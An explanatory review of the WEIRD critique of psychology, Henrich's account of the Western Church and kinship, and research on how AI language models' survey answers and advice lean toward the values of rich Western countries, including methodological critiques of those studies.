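# WEIRD psychology and "Which Humans?": whose values AI language models reflect

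## The WEIRD critique of psychology and Henrich's historical explanation

A language model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and then produces text of its own. People ask these systems about marriage, religion, politics and how to treat their parents, and the answers favor some values over others. This is partly because some societies wrote far more of the training text than others. Alignment training also contributes. In this stage, which follows the initial training on text, developers shape how a model behaves and which values its answers favor, often using human ratings. To study whose values a model reflects, researchers need a record of what people around the world value. They often use the World Values Survey, a repeated survey of adults in many countries about morality, religion, family, politics and trust. Its seventh wave ran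 from 2017 to 2022.

In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) argued that the behavioral sciences had treated one unusual population as representative of humanity. They called it WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. The term describes both such societies and the people who grow up in them. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist by training, proposed a historical cause for WEIRD psychology in a 2020 book. In 2023, he, Mohammad Atari and others made the same criticism of AI in "Which Humans?".

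### Who takes part in psychology experiments

The critique starts from a count of who takes part in psychology studies. The psychologist Jeffrey Arnett reviewed the top journals in six subfields of psychology from 2003 to 2007 and found that 96% of subjects came from Western industrialized countries, which hold 12% of the world's population, and that 68% came from the United States alone. In the leading journal of social psychology, two-thirds of the American samples were made up entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses. Henrich and colleagues calculated that a random American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to be in a study as a random person from outside the West. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still puts the share of participants from the United States, Canada and a few Western European countries above 90%.

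Narrow sampling matters mainly if people respond differently across populations and Westerners are far from the middle of the human range. To check, Henrich and colleagues reviewed existing comparisons in four steps: industrialized societies against small-scale ones (foragers, herders, subsistence farmers), Western against non-Western industrialized societies, Americans against other Westerners, and American students and graduates against other Americans. At each step, the people psychologists usually study tended to be at one end of the range. The evidence is much thinner for some steps than for others. No research program had systematically compared Americans with other Westerners, so that step relies on scattered findings, such as a survey in six Western countries in which only the Americans preferred a choice of 50 ice cream flavors to a choice of 10.

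One of the paper's best-known examples is now in dispute. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one line look longer. In data from the 1960s, American undergraduates showed the strongest illusion of any group and San foragers of the Kalahari showed none. The usual explanation was that Americans grow up among carpentered corners. Amir and Firestone (2025) assembled evidence against that explanation in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*. According to Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart*, the illusion persists with curved lines and even with dots in place of lines, which is hard to explain by exposure to corners. Researchers still disagree about how much culture shapes vision in general, but the paper's argument about fairness and morality doesn't depend on the answer.

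### Bargaining games in small-scale societies

That case rests partly on games with real money. In the Ultimatum Game, an experimenter gives a sum to two anonymous people who play only once. The proposer offers the responder a share. If the responder accepts, both keep their parts, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Students in the United States, Europe and Asia typically offer between 40% and 50%, and they often refuse offers below about 30%. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knew this would offer the smallest amount possible. By the mid-1990s, some researchers took the students' behavior as evidence that the whole human species had evolved a sense of fairness.

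The Dictator Game removes the responder's power to refuse. Because the proposer does not have to worry about rejection, the offer is a better measure of willingness to share.

Researchers on two linked projects ran these games in 23 small-scale societies in Africa, Amazonia, Oceania, Siberia and New Guinea. Henrich and colleagues present results for 15 populations from the second project, including a sample of non-student American adults. In the Dictator Game, the Americans made the highest average offer, nearly double that of the Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, or the Tsimane, who forage and garden in the Bolivian Amazon. In the Ultimatum Game, only the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea offered more than the Americans. As a measure of punishment, Henrich and colleagues also report the offer that would earn a proposer the most money, given how often people in that society refuse each amount.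 This figure is high where people reject low offers. The Americans tied with the Sursurunga, at five times the level of 70% of the other societies. In some of the smallest societies, proposers made low offers and responders accepted them.

So the Americans are extreme but not unique, and the Sursurunga show that small-scale societies are not all alike. Involvement in markets and participation in a world religion each independently predicted a population's generosity. Larger communities punished more. Henrich and colleagues suggest that economists had been measuring a particular set of norms for dealing with money and strangers, which spread along with markets and large settlements. They add that if theorists of fairness had worked only with Tsimane data, they would have built a different evolutionary model that fit their evidence well.

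### Moral reasoning

Lawrence Kohlberg, whose theory of moral development was long the most influential, held that people move through up to three levels. At the first, young children judge an act by its physical consequences and the pleasure or pain it brings. At the second, conventional level, people judge by external standards, such as what maintains their group's social order. Some then reach a third, post-conventional level and reason from abstract principles of justice and individual rights.

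A meta-analysis of data from 27 countries found post-conventional reasoning, the top level of Kohlberg's scale of moral development, in every urban Western sample and in no small-scale society. Lack of schooling can't be the whole reason, because faculty members at Kuwait University scored below typical Western adults, and the older ones scored no higher than the younger. These results could mean that most people never reach moral maturity, or that the top of the scale describes one culture's morality. Henrich and colleagues point toward the second interpretation when they remark that the highest level matches the moral code in most Western constitutions.

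In 1997, Richard Shweder and colleagues proposed three ethics as an alternative to the ladder. The ethic of autonomy concerns justice, rights and harm. The ethic of community concerns meeting the obligations that come with one's role in a family or group. The ethic of divinity holds that people carry something holy that they must not degrade, so food, sex and hygiene can be moral matters even when nobody is hurt. Secular, well-off Westerners rely on the ethic of autonomy to a degree that is rare elsewhere. A similar difference exists within the United States, where college-educated people reason almost exclusively within the ethic of autonomy, while people without a college education also draw on the other two. An AI model's advice could therefore take careful account of harm, fairness and consent and still draw only on the ethic of autonomy.

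### What the 2010 paper left out

Henrich and colleagues also expected that a full accounting would reveal many similarities between populations, and they listed some. People in very different societies recognize the same basic facial expressions and come to understand that others can hold false beliefs. In all 37 populations studied, men gave more weight than women to a partner's looks. Once researchers controlled for age, sex and similar factors, students in many countries were equally willing to punish free-riders, meaning players who put little into a common pot. The list also included the five-factor structure of personality, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that two factors fit best among the Tsimane, and neither resembles any of the five.

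The 2010 review also set personal values aside, because it examined things that psychologists had assumed to be universal, and everyone already expected values to differ between individuals and therefore between societies. This omission matters a good deal for later uses of the WEIRD idea. The review gives strong reasons to doubt that American students represent humanity in how they bargain or make moral judgments, but it does not measure how much countries' values differ or overlap.

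Henrich and his coauthors also warned against dividing the world into WEIRD and non-WEIRD. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares this to sorting animals into penguins and non-penguins, since knowing that cobras and robins are both non-penguins tells you almost nothing about either. Henrich's team also warned against placing every society on a single scale from less to more WEIRD, and against reading a theory into the acronym.

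### Are Westerners outliers, or are the tests Western?

Twenty-eight commentaries accompanied the paper, most of them friendly. Medin and Bennis (2010), in *Weirdness is In the Eye of the Beholder*, fully agreed that psychology relied too heavily on WEIRD subjects, but doubted that those subjects are so unusual. If researchers could have started with any of 1,000 populations, the chance that they happened to start with the most extreme one is one in a thousand. Medin and Bennis thought a more likely explanation was a "home-field disadvantage", in which researchers study what matters in their own culture and keep the tests that work well on the people around them. If American psychologists spent decades studying humor with American students and dropped the jokes that students didn't find funny, the remaining jokes would get fewer laughs abroad, and Americans would appear to have an extreme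 sense of humor. Medin and Bennis concluded that if Chinese rice farmers had founded psychology, the rice farmers would be the outliers.

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) responded to this charge in *Beyond WEIRD* and maintained that WEIRD people are psychologically unusual. Some of the best evidence for their view is in the original review. A test tuned to Westerners should produce weaker effects elsewhere, but it is harder to see why it would produce new ones. Yet in almost half of the small-scale societies, people refused Ultimatum Game offers for being too generous. And when researchers ran a cooperation game with students in many industrialized countries, many players in about half of the samples paid to punish those who had contributed *more* than they had. Typical Western undergraduates rarely do either. The home-field objection is still strong for findings like the Müller-Lyer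 illusion, which entered the textbooks because it works so well on Western students. Researchers also can't test the objection properly while so few experiments originate outside the West.

In *Weird people, yes, but also weird experiments*, Baumard and Sperber (2010) criticized the economic games. Nobody in ordinary life receives free money and then has to divide it with someone they know nothing about, so players must decide for themselves whose money it is and whether it is a gift or a wage. The Lamalera, who hunt collectively, may regard the money as joint property and share it generously, while the Tsimane and the Machiguenga, who garden alone, may regard it as their own. These groups could have the same sense of fairness and apply it to different situations. Baumard and Sperber proposed telling them where the money came from and how the players are related, then testing whether they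 weigh rights, contributions and personal ties in the same way.

Baumard and Sperber's warning seems right, though their account of Westerners fits the data poorly. They suggest that people in large anonymous societies may feel no particular duty to share with a stranger. That would predict low offers, but the American adults made the highest offers in the Dictator Game. Henrich and colleagues answered that researchers using the games had combined them with ethnographic fieldwork. Baumard and Sperber granted that differences in interpretation are themselves psychological and cultural. The remaining dispute is about how deep the differences go. It also arises with surveys, where two people can hold the same value and still give different answers because they picture different circumstances.

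### The Church, kinship and trust in strangers

The 2010 paper took no position on what caused the differences, so its findings don't depend on the explanation Henrich later gave in *The WEIRDest People in the World* (2020). That explanation begins with the family. According to Drew Pendergrass's Harvard Magazine article *Can the Catholic Church Help Explain Western Psychology?*, farming rewarded groups that could work closely together, so in many farming societies extended families lived together, people married within their own community, and custom often allowed polygamy.

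The Western Church broke up Europe's extended kin networks. A church council in 305 forbade a widower to marry his late wife's sister. Around 600, Pope Gregory I banned marriage between first cousins, and the ban eventually reached sixth cousins, in-laws and godparents. The Church also fought polygamy, discouraged arranged marriages, ended legal adoption and often required newlyweds to set up their own household. Its motives remain somewhat unclear. Henrich doesn't think anyone foresaw the results.

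The sociologist Fenggang Yang summarized the remaining steps in a 2022 symposium on the book in *Religion, Brain & Behavior*. Smaller families with weaker ties could no longer rely on a clan, and the Church became their safety net. Over generations, people grew more individualist, less conformist and more analytical. They came to trust strangers, apply the same rules to kin and non-kin, and judge acts by the intentions behind them. Such people could join guilds, towns and universities with non-relatives, trade in impersonal markets and take part in government. Henrich adds that these institutions then loosened kinship further, which reinforced the process.

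Jonathan Schulz, Duman Bahrami-Rad, Jonathan Beauchamp and Henrich published the main statistical test in *Science* in 2019. They used records of medieval bishoprics to estimate how long each population had lived under the Western Church, and scored the intensity of kinship from customs such as cousin marriage, polygamy and shared households. They measured psychology with surveys, experiments and other data, including the parking tickets run up in New York by United Nations diplomats, whose immunity meant they didn't have to pay. Populations with longer exposure to the Church had weaker extended families and more independent minds, even after the team controlled for physical environment, Roman roads and medieval universities. Across countries, each additional century under the Church was associated with a drop of about a quarter of a standard deviation in kinship intensity. Beauchamp told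 reporters that the team was "just establishing a statistical link".

### How well the explanation holds up

The weak point of any such correlation is that countries are not independent cases. Neighbors and former colonies resemble each other in many ways. Passmore and Watts, in *WEIRD People and The Western Church*, reran the analysis using a family tree of languages to account for shared ancestry. The effect of a century under the Church fell from 0.23 to 0.06 standard deviations, which is small but probably not zero. They also questioned the direction of causation. Monogamy seems to have been common in Europe long before the Church had a marriage policy, and church decrees may have recorded a change already under way.

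Henrich (2022), in *Cognitive bugs, alternative models, and new data*, replied that language is the wrong thing to hold constant. The Church and its converts spread their languages along with their marriage rules, so controlling for language removes part of the effect it should isolate. He also complained that his critics had picked his weakest evidence. Better evidence that the Church changed families comes from comparing regions within the same European country, where longer exposure to the Church predicts less cousin marriage in the twentieth century. Words for relatives are also good evidence of this change. English speakers call a husband's sister a "sister-in-law", meaning a sister under Church law, and the German dialects adopted similar terms, except Yiddish, whose speakers were outside the Church.

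The next link, from families to trust, looks weaker. Yang noticed that Henrich's regional charts cover Spain, Italy, France and Turkey, and judged that without Turkey the trend line for trust in strangers would be flat. Daniel Seligson, a physicist who studies economic development, disputed the same link in a review for the magazine Persuasion, using raw data that Schulz had given him. Across roughly 75 countries, kinship intensity accounted for about 18% of the variation in how people trust outsiders relative to insiders. A rival explanation, based on whether a country has a communist past or a Muslim majority, accounted for 33%. Seligson put the odds at 100 to 1 in favor of the rival and declared the book's thesis false.

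His figures don't support a conclusion that strong. Preference for cousin marriage is part of the kinship score, and Passmore and Watts note that one form of it, between the children of two brothers or two sisters, is uncommon outside Arab societies. The "Muslim majority" variable may therefore include some of the kinship effect it is meant to replace. A comparison of whole countries also doesn't test Henrich's comparisons within countries. The communist part of the rival explanation is harder to reconcile with Henrich's theory, because it suggests that a few decades of communist rule can have a lasting effect on trust, which a theory about medieval marriage would not predict.

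East Asia poses a different problem for Henrich's account. Yang points out that Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and China, with or without Christianity, grew rich almost as soon as they adopted most of the same marriage practices, not centuries later. Overseas Chinese merchants also prospered through the family networks that are supposed to hold commerce back. This makes it doubtful that the psychology has to come first, though it doesn't refute an account of how things began in Europe, because latecomers can copy institutions that took Europe centuries to develop.

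The anthropologist Agustín Fuentes objected to what the book passes over. In 583 pages he counted "colonialism" twice and "slavery" three times. The book charts the rising income per head of the United States from 1800 onward as a sign of WEIRD prosperity, but in 1850 that average credited slaveholders with wealth that enslaved people had produced. He also worried that a contrast between trusting, hardworking, analytical Westerners and everyone else echoes older racist arguments, even though Henrich intends nothing of the sort. (Another anthropologist, Greg Downey, had already complained that the acronym flatters its subjects, and proposed MYOPICS instead, with letters for materialist, self-obsessed and sedentary among others.)

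Henrich answered that conquest and slavery need explaining themselves and are not first causes, since the Romans, the Aztecs and many other expanding societies practiced both without producing an industrial revolution. He added that his theory leaves no room for racial explanations, because it accounts for differences between regions of Italy and traces the whole development to an accident of religious doctrine. His reply has some force on the question of why Europe's expansion began. It doesn't settle how much of the later wealth came from enslaved labor and colonies, even though the book, according to its subtitle, is about how the West became "particularly prosperous" as well as psychologically peculiar.

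## Language models' answers to surveys of human values

A system that learns from text written mostly in WEIRD societies might reproduce WEIRD psychology, whatever its cause. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) tested this by treating GPT as one more country in the World Values Survey and checking which countries' answers were closest to its own. They took this approach because AI researchers kept comparing models with "humans" in general.

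*Which Humans?* put the survey's questions to GPT and collected 1,000 answers to each, about as many as a national sample provides. (*Measuring the Machine* (2026), a review of such studies, lists the model as GPT-3.5.) Cleaning the data left 262 variables to compare with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. Across all the variables, GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, and then to a group of Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest away. The resemblance to WEIRD countries was especially strong on political attitudes.

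### How the main result works

Atari and colleagues calculated the paper's best-known number in two steps. They first correlated GPT's answers with each nation's average answers across all the variables. This correlation is high if GPT tends to give higher ratings on the variables where people in that nation give higher ratings. The researchers then used these correlations as similarity scores and correlated them with each nation's cultural distance from the United States.

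Here is an invented example with four questions, each on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Divorce is justifiable | God is important | Democracy is important | The death penalty is justifiable | Step 1: correlation with the model | Cultural distance from the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 | | |
| Country A | 7 | 3 | 6 | 4 | .99 | .02 |
| Country B | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | .45 | .10 |
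| Country C | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | −.14 | .18 |

Step 2 correlates the last two columns. Similarity falls steadily as distance grows, so the result is close to −1. In the real data, the correlation was −.70 across the 49 nations with a distance score, and −.72 when calculated from ranks. The relationship also held when the team allowed for neighboring countries resembling each other, the problem that weakened the statistical case for Henrich's account of the Church.

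The paper's abstract presents the −.70 correlation as a finding about GPT's performance on cognitive tasks. This is a mistake, or at least very loose wording, because the calculation uses only survey answers about values, politics and social attitudes.

A more serious concern is that both sides of the correlation come from the World Values Survey. Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues built the distance measure from answers that 170,247 people gave in earlier rounds, between 2005 and 2014, according to *Social networks are shaped by culturally contingent assessments of social competence*, which borrows the measure. A model that gave the average American answer to every question would produce a strong negative correlation almost automatically, because the distance score already measures how far each country's answers are from American ones. So the −.70 is mostly another way of saying that GPT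 answers like Americans. Still, the correlation would have been near zero if GPT had been equally close to every country, and probably positive if GPT had been closest to Pakistan.

### Word groups and "I am"

Two cognitive tasks in the paper avoid this circularity. In the first, people see three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and pick the two that are most closely related. Hair and beard belong to the same category, while hair and shampoo are related by use. WEIRD people tend to group by category, and people elsewhere more often group by relationship. Atari and colleagues gave GPT 20 such sets, repeated the task 1,100 times, and compared the results with data from 31 human populations. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

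In the second task, people complete sentences that begin "I am". WEIRD people mostly name personal traits, such as being hard-working or athletic, while people in other societies more often name family ties and social roles. The team changed the task for GPT, asking it to list ten ways that "an average person" might identify themselves, and it mostly listed personal traits. This is evidence of how GPT describes a typical person rather than itself. The description is poor because most people aren't WEIRD, though a model questioned in English might reasonably answer for the average English speaker.

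### Western or rich?

Atari and colleagues also compared GPT's similarity to each nation with figures from outside the survey. Similarity correlated at .85 with the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, at .85 with income per head, and at .69 with the share of people who use the internet. Most of these correlations are stronger than the one with cultural distance, but the comparison is rough because the distance score covers fewer nations. "Rich and educated" may describe the countries that GPT resembles better than "Western" does. Uruguay's position next to the United States also supports this description.

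Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values Prevail?*, separated the five letters of WEIRD. They asked a version of GPT-3.5 47 of the survey's questions on social values and compared the probability it gave each option with the share of people choosing that option in 64 countries and territories. Taken one at a time, all five letters predicted a better match. When the team put them into a single model, only "rich" and "Western" still mattered, and "rich" mattered more. Schooling added nothing detectable once income was in the model, so the "educated" half of the alternative is doubtful. East Asian societies and Russia also matched fairly well once the researchers told the model which country to answer for. (Henrich himself has argued against taking the acronym apart like this.)

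Atari and colleagues also reduced the 262 variables to a smaller number of underlying dimensions. GPT again fell near WEIRD countries on the first two, which captured 34.3% of the variation, but it was an outlier from all the human populations on the third and fourth. The United States can therefore be the country closest to GPT and still differ from it noticeably.

Models' answers also vary less than those of people within any real country. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) asked models to answer as a "typical person". Their average answers fell among those of Catholic European countries, but the models' answers varied far less than people's.

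Atari and colleagues thought the most likely cause was training data from WEIRD populations, which they summed up as "WEIRD in, WEIRD out". They didn't test this idea, which would have required comparing models trained on different text. Qi and colleagues partly tested it with three stand-ins for how much a country contributes to the training text. The number of internet users in a country was unrelated to how well the model matched it, and the percentage of the population online didn't help explain the pattern either. A rating of internet freedom explained part of it, but free countries may also supply more of the people who rate models' answers during alignment training, so this result can't separate the two possible causes.

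### Asking in other languages

MacAndrew (2026), in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, reports from an interview with Atari that the team repeated its analysis with newer models and with the questions in Spanish, and that the results hardly changed. If English text were the whole problem, changing the language might have fixed it, because the model could draw on what speakers of that language have written. But Spanish is a fairly weak test, because GPT's answers in English were already close to those of Uruguay, a Spanish-speaking country.

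*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) reports a much larger test, which put 63 items from two value surveys to ten models in 11 languages and collected 332,640 answers. Native speakers corrected the translations. Changing the language changed the answers, but every model stayed closest to the same few countries in the dataset: the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Japan's presence is another reason to doubt that "Western" is the right word. The models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and took progressive positions on some, such as social tolerance. Their neutrality may explain some of the resemblance, since a model that stays near the middle of the scale will look most like countries whose averages are also near the middle.

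In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini 13 questions about whether an action is ever justifiable, using the exact wording and languages that interviewers had used in each country. For countries with several languages, they weighted the model's answers by how many people had taken the survey in each language. The answers again varied by language, but they still matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Differences between WEIRD countries and the rest were smaller in the model's answers than in the survey.

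That shrinkage came mainly from questions about homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex. On these topics, the model's answers stayed within the range typical of WEIRD countries whatever the language. At one point Vicario and colleagues describe the model as stricter than people outside the West on these subjects. Their own discussion implies that it is more permissive, because people in WEIRD countries accept these behaviors more than people elsewhere do.

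The model's answers on other topics don't follow the WEIRD pattern. It rated bribery, tax cheating and fare dodging more harshly than people almost anywhere did. On political violence, which people in nearly every country reject, its answers varied widely between languages and were often near the middle of the scale. Vicario and colleagues suspect these answers depend on what kind of violence the question brings to mind, much as players in the economic games may have pictured different situations. GPT-4o-mini is a small, older model, so the details may not hold for other models.

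### Models made in China

Nearly all the early evidence came from American models. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models from Chinese companies with ten from American ones, using two questionnaires. The first consisted of 19 questions from the World Values Survey about which actions are justifiable, which 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents had answered. The second was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how strongly people endorse care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. About 500 people from each country had completed it.

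All 20 models answered both questionnaires more like Americans than like Chinese people. On a similarity scale from −1 to 1, the gap on the World Values Survey questions was about .30, and it was only .03 smaller for the Chinese models. Asking the questions in the language of the respondents' country, such as Chinese for China, raised similarity only slightly, by about .04.

Care contributed most to the gap on the moral questionnaire. Models and Americans gave care their highest ratings, while Chinese respondents rated it about average. When Haslett and colleagues removed the care items, the gap shrank by roughly a third. No single World Values Survey question accounted for nearly as large a share. Models and Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than Chinese respondents, and less accepting of corporal punishment and of claiming government benefits dishonestly. The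 Chinese models were, if anything, slightly more accepting of homosexuality than the American ones, even though China's government requires AI systems to reflect "socialist core values".

The moral questionnaire doesn't separate the two countries very well. The average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese respondents. But the models' answers leaned toward the Americans' by a far larger margin, and the World Values Survey questions don't have this problem.

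Haslett and colleagues could only speculate about the cause. About half the text on the web is in English, and Chinese developers may have trained some models on the output of American ones, as OpenAI has alleged of DeepSeek. Alignment training could also explain the result on care, because developers in both countries train models to be harmless.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, think the training-data explanation is too simple. They tested 12 models on ten questions that place countries on a well-known map of values. One axis runs from survival values to self-expression values, which include tolerance, trust and political participation. The other runs from traditional to secular values. Three sizes of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model trained heavily on Chinese text, all landed in the self-expression half, along with every other model they could place.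 They couldn't place AceGPT, a model adapted for Arabic, because it never answered the question about national pride. When they filled in a middle score for that question as an illustration, AceGPT landed nearer to East Asia and Eastern Europe than to any Arab country.

This is some evidence against the idea that a model's values simply follow the main language of its training text, but it doesn't rule out training data as a cause. AceGPT's developers added the Arabic text after the initial training, and Qwen's developers also included text in other languages. Nguyen and Ahmad also asked all their questions in English.

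### Do the answers measure anything stable?

Another objection is that these answers may reflect the test more than the model. In 2025, Jackson Lu, Lesley Luyang Song and Lu Doris Zhang reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that GPT and the Chinese model Ernie gave more collectivist answers in Chinese and more individualist ones in English. Sun and Wang (2025) retested this claim in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, using eight models and 30 to 60 items per experiment, compared with 4 to 12 in most of the original tasks. They found no overall effect of language or of a model's country of origin. A few models shifted on a few tasks, but none did so consistently. Sun and Wang concluded that the "cultural tendencies" were artifacts of particular models and tasks.

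The retest differed from the original study. Sun and Wang wrote new items because Lu and colleagues hadn't published theirs, and also required the models to give reasons. In one experiment, they told the models in both languages to answer as an average Chinese person, which could easily hide an effect of language. Still, their results from a larger set of models and items make the original claim look too broad.

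They were challenging the claim that switching languages switches a model's culture. They didn't compare the models with any human population, so they didn't retest "Which Humans?". A model that gives much the same answers in Chinese and English could lean Western in both, which is roughly what Haslett and colleagues found.

The general concern that models' survey answers are fragile applies to "Which Humans?" and its successors. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 opinion questions and changed only the format, for example by reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Khan and colleagues also reexamined a report that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. When they added a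 "no preference" option, the model chose it in every comparison. They want researchers to choose their methods in advance and look for ways their own results could fail, but they don't regard surveys of models as fundamentally invalid.

Nguyen and Ahmad measured the same kind of noise by repeating each question with different random seeds and with 30 versions of the instructions. The variation within a model was larger than the differences between models in 42% of the cases. A friendly or combative tone in the instructions could move a model by up to 2.4 units on the map of values, about as far as some countries are from each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings. Llama 3.1 didn't answer that question or the one about abortion under any wording, so the method loses data on some of the questions that best separate countries.

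These results undermine precise claims, such as which country a model is nearest to or which of two models is more Western. They are weaker evidence against the claim that models as a group lean toward the values of rich Western countries. Nguyen and Ahmad's ratio compares noise with the differences between models, so a high ratio means that the models are hard to tell apart, but they could still all lean the same way. On average, the friendly and combative tones pushed the models further toward self-expression and secular values, so the lean doesn't come from using a neutral tone. Researchers have also found a similar lean using repeated answers, option probabilities, different questionnaires and many languages, so it is unlikely to come from one quirk of format.

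Interpreting the answers is harder. Sun and Wang point out that a questionnaire about collectivism assumes the respondent has a self to describe. Nguyen and Ahmad add that a model could answer every question with perfect consistency and still lack the attitudes that the questions measure in people. A person in Lima or Oslo who is asked whether most people can be trusted can think of neighbors, employers and police officers they have dealt with, but a model has only text about such people and its alignment training to draw on.

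## Models' advice and their estimates of other peoples' values

A language model's answers to value surveys may be a poor guide to the advice it gives. People rarely ask a model to rate divorce on a scale from 1 to 10, but they do ask whether to leave their husband or wife. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) warned against assuming that models' survey answers correlate with their behavior in everyday use just because people's do.

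A model's survey answers also don't show what it knows about other societies. A model could rate divorce as acceptable and still accurately estimate how Nigerians would rate it. So researchers have to test a model's advice and its knowledge of other societies separately.

### Advice on ten personal dilemmas

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, tested the advice of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?" In one, a woman's husband and both their families expect her to give up her career after the wedding. In others, a family presses for an arranged marriage, or an eldest child with aging parents has a chance to work abroad. For nine countries, each model received every dilemma in three versions: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in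 English with that sentence. For the United States, each model received only an English version without the sentence. This produced 840 responses.

Two other AI models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, scored each response from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata averaged the two scores and subtracted a score for the user's country, which was based on one World Values Survey question and converted to the same scale.

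In one dilemma, a user must choose between their community's yearly religious event and a chance to present their work at an important professional one. The matching survey question asks how important religion is in people's lives, and the figures are 1.09 for Nigeria, 4.06 for Germany and 5.00 for Japan. Suppose the judges score a response 3 and 4, for an average of 3.5. For a Nigerian user, the gap is 3.5 − 1.09 = +2.41, so the advice counts as far too individualist. For the same response, the gap is −0.56 for a German user and −1.50 for a Japanese user, so the advice counts as too collectivist for both.

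The average gap across all responses was +0.76. It was similar for GPT-5.4 (+0.92) and Claude (+0.89), and lower for Gemini (+0.46). The averages below come from the audit's published scores and are rounded.

| Country | Advice | Local survey figure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.9 | 2.1 | +1.9 |
| Russia | 4.0 | 2.8 | +1.2 |
| China | 3.7 | 2.5 | +1.2 |
| Brazil | 4.1 | 3.2 | +0.9 |
| India | 3.0 | 2.2 | +0.8 |
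| Germany | 4.2 | 3.5 | +0.7 |
| United States | 4.2 | 3.6 | +0.6 |
| South Korea | 3.9 | 3.3 | +0.5 |
| Mexico | 3.7 | 3.5 | +0.2 |
| Japan | 3.7 | 4.1 | −0.4 |

Nigeria has by far the largest gap, at +1.85 before rounding. Jeripity Venkata ranks India second, but India comes after Russia, China and Brazil in the published scores.

The advice was more individualist than the survey figures even for Germany and the United States, by nearly as much as the average for all ten countries. If the models simply gave Western advice to everyone, the gap for these two countries should be close to zero. Either the models are more individualist than Westerners, or the advice scores and the survey figures aren't on the same scale.

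### Problems with the survey figures

The scale seems to use the wrong survey questions for four of its five topics. Jeripity Venkata describes the questions as measuring religion, obedience, attitudes to divorce, deference to authority and gender roles, but only the religion question matches its number in the World Values Survey questionnaire. The other four numbers belong to questions about whether men make better business executives, whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, confidence in the government, and confidence in universities. The figures also seem to fit these questions. On the one labeled "authority", for example, China is at the bottom of the scale and Mexico at the top, which is plausible for distrust of government. So the audit seems to have compared advice about a wife's career with confidence in universities.

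Several countries also have figures of exactly 1.00 or 5.00. A national average could only be that extreme if every respondent gave the same answer, so the figures are probably positions relative to other countries. In that case, the +0.76 is a judge's absolute score minus a country's relative position, so its exact size means little.

This problem affects the result for Japan most. Jeripity Venkata takes the reversal as a sign that the models rely on an outdated stereotype of Japan as hierarchical and group-oriented. But Japan's figure is 5.00 for four of the ten dilemmas, and no advice can score above 5. The reversal persisted when Jeripity Venkata dropped the three dilemmas about marriage and gender, but two of the four with a figure of 5.00 remained. The models did give Japanese users less individualist advice than they gave Americans, which could come from a stereotype or from a reasonable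 adjustment.

The finding about workplaces is somewhat better supported. Advice on whether to challenge a manager was 0.26 points more collectivist than the survey figures, the only clear gap in that direction. Those figures measure confidence in the government, which is an odd comparison for this dilemma. However, the audit used the same figures for a student who wants to leave a degree their parents chose and for a patient who doubts a doctor's prescription, and in both cases the advice was more individualist than the figures. So the models were more deferential toward a boss than toward parents or a doctor. Jeripity Venkata suspects that the models were influenced by management forums and human-resources guides, where the usual advice to employees is to work within the hierarchy.

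The advice scores don't depend on the survey. They were well above the midpoint of 3 for every country except India, where they were almost exactly 3. The models also adjusted to the user. All the Nigerian prompts were in English, and adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered the average from 4.17 to about 3.8. Switching from English to the local language had a less consistent effect. When the user had named their country, it made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist, with no clear effect on GPT-5.4's.

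These scores depend on the reliability of the two AI judges, whose ratings correlated only moderately, at .575. Both judges may lean the same way as the models they scored, as Jeripity Venkata acknowledges, and nobody from the ten countries checked their ratings. The dilemmas may also have favored individualist advice, because many of the people in them already want the individualist option. The wife doesn't want to give up her career, and a user whose family opposes therapy feels they "genuinely need help". A model that simply supported its user would be rated individualist on both.

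### Advice in real conversations

Models often support their users. Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (2025) analyzed 308,210 conversations with Claude that called for some value judgment, drawn from 700,000 anonymized conversations from one week in February 2025. Claude strongly supported the user's own values in 28.2% of the analyzed conversations and strongly resisted them in 3.0%. In another 6.6%, it acknowledged the user's values but added a different perspective, most often when people asked for psychological or interpersonal advice. In these conversations, users expressed values like self-improvement, and Claude responded with values related to empathy.

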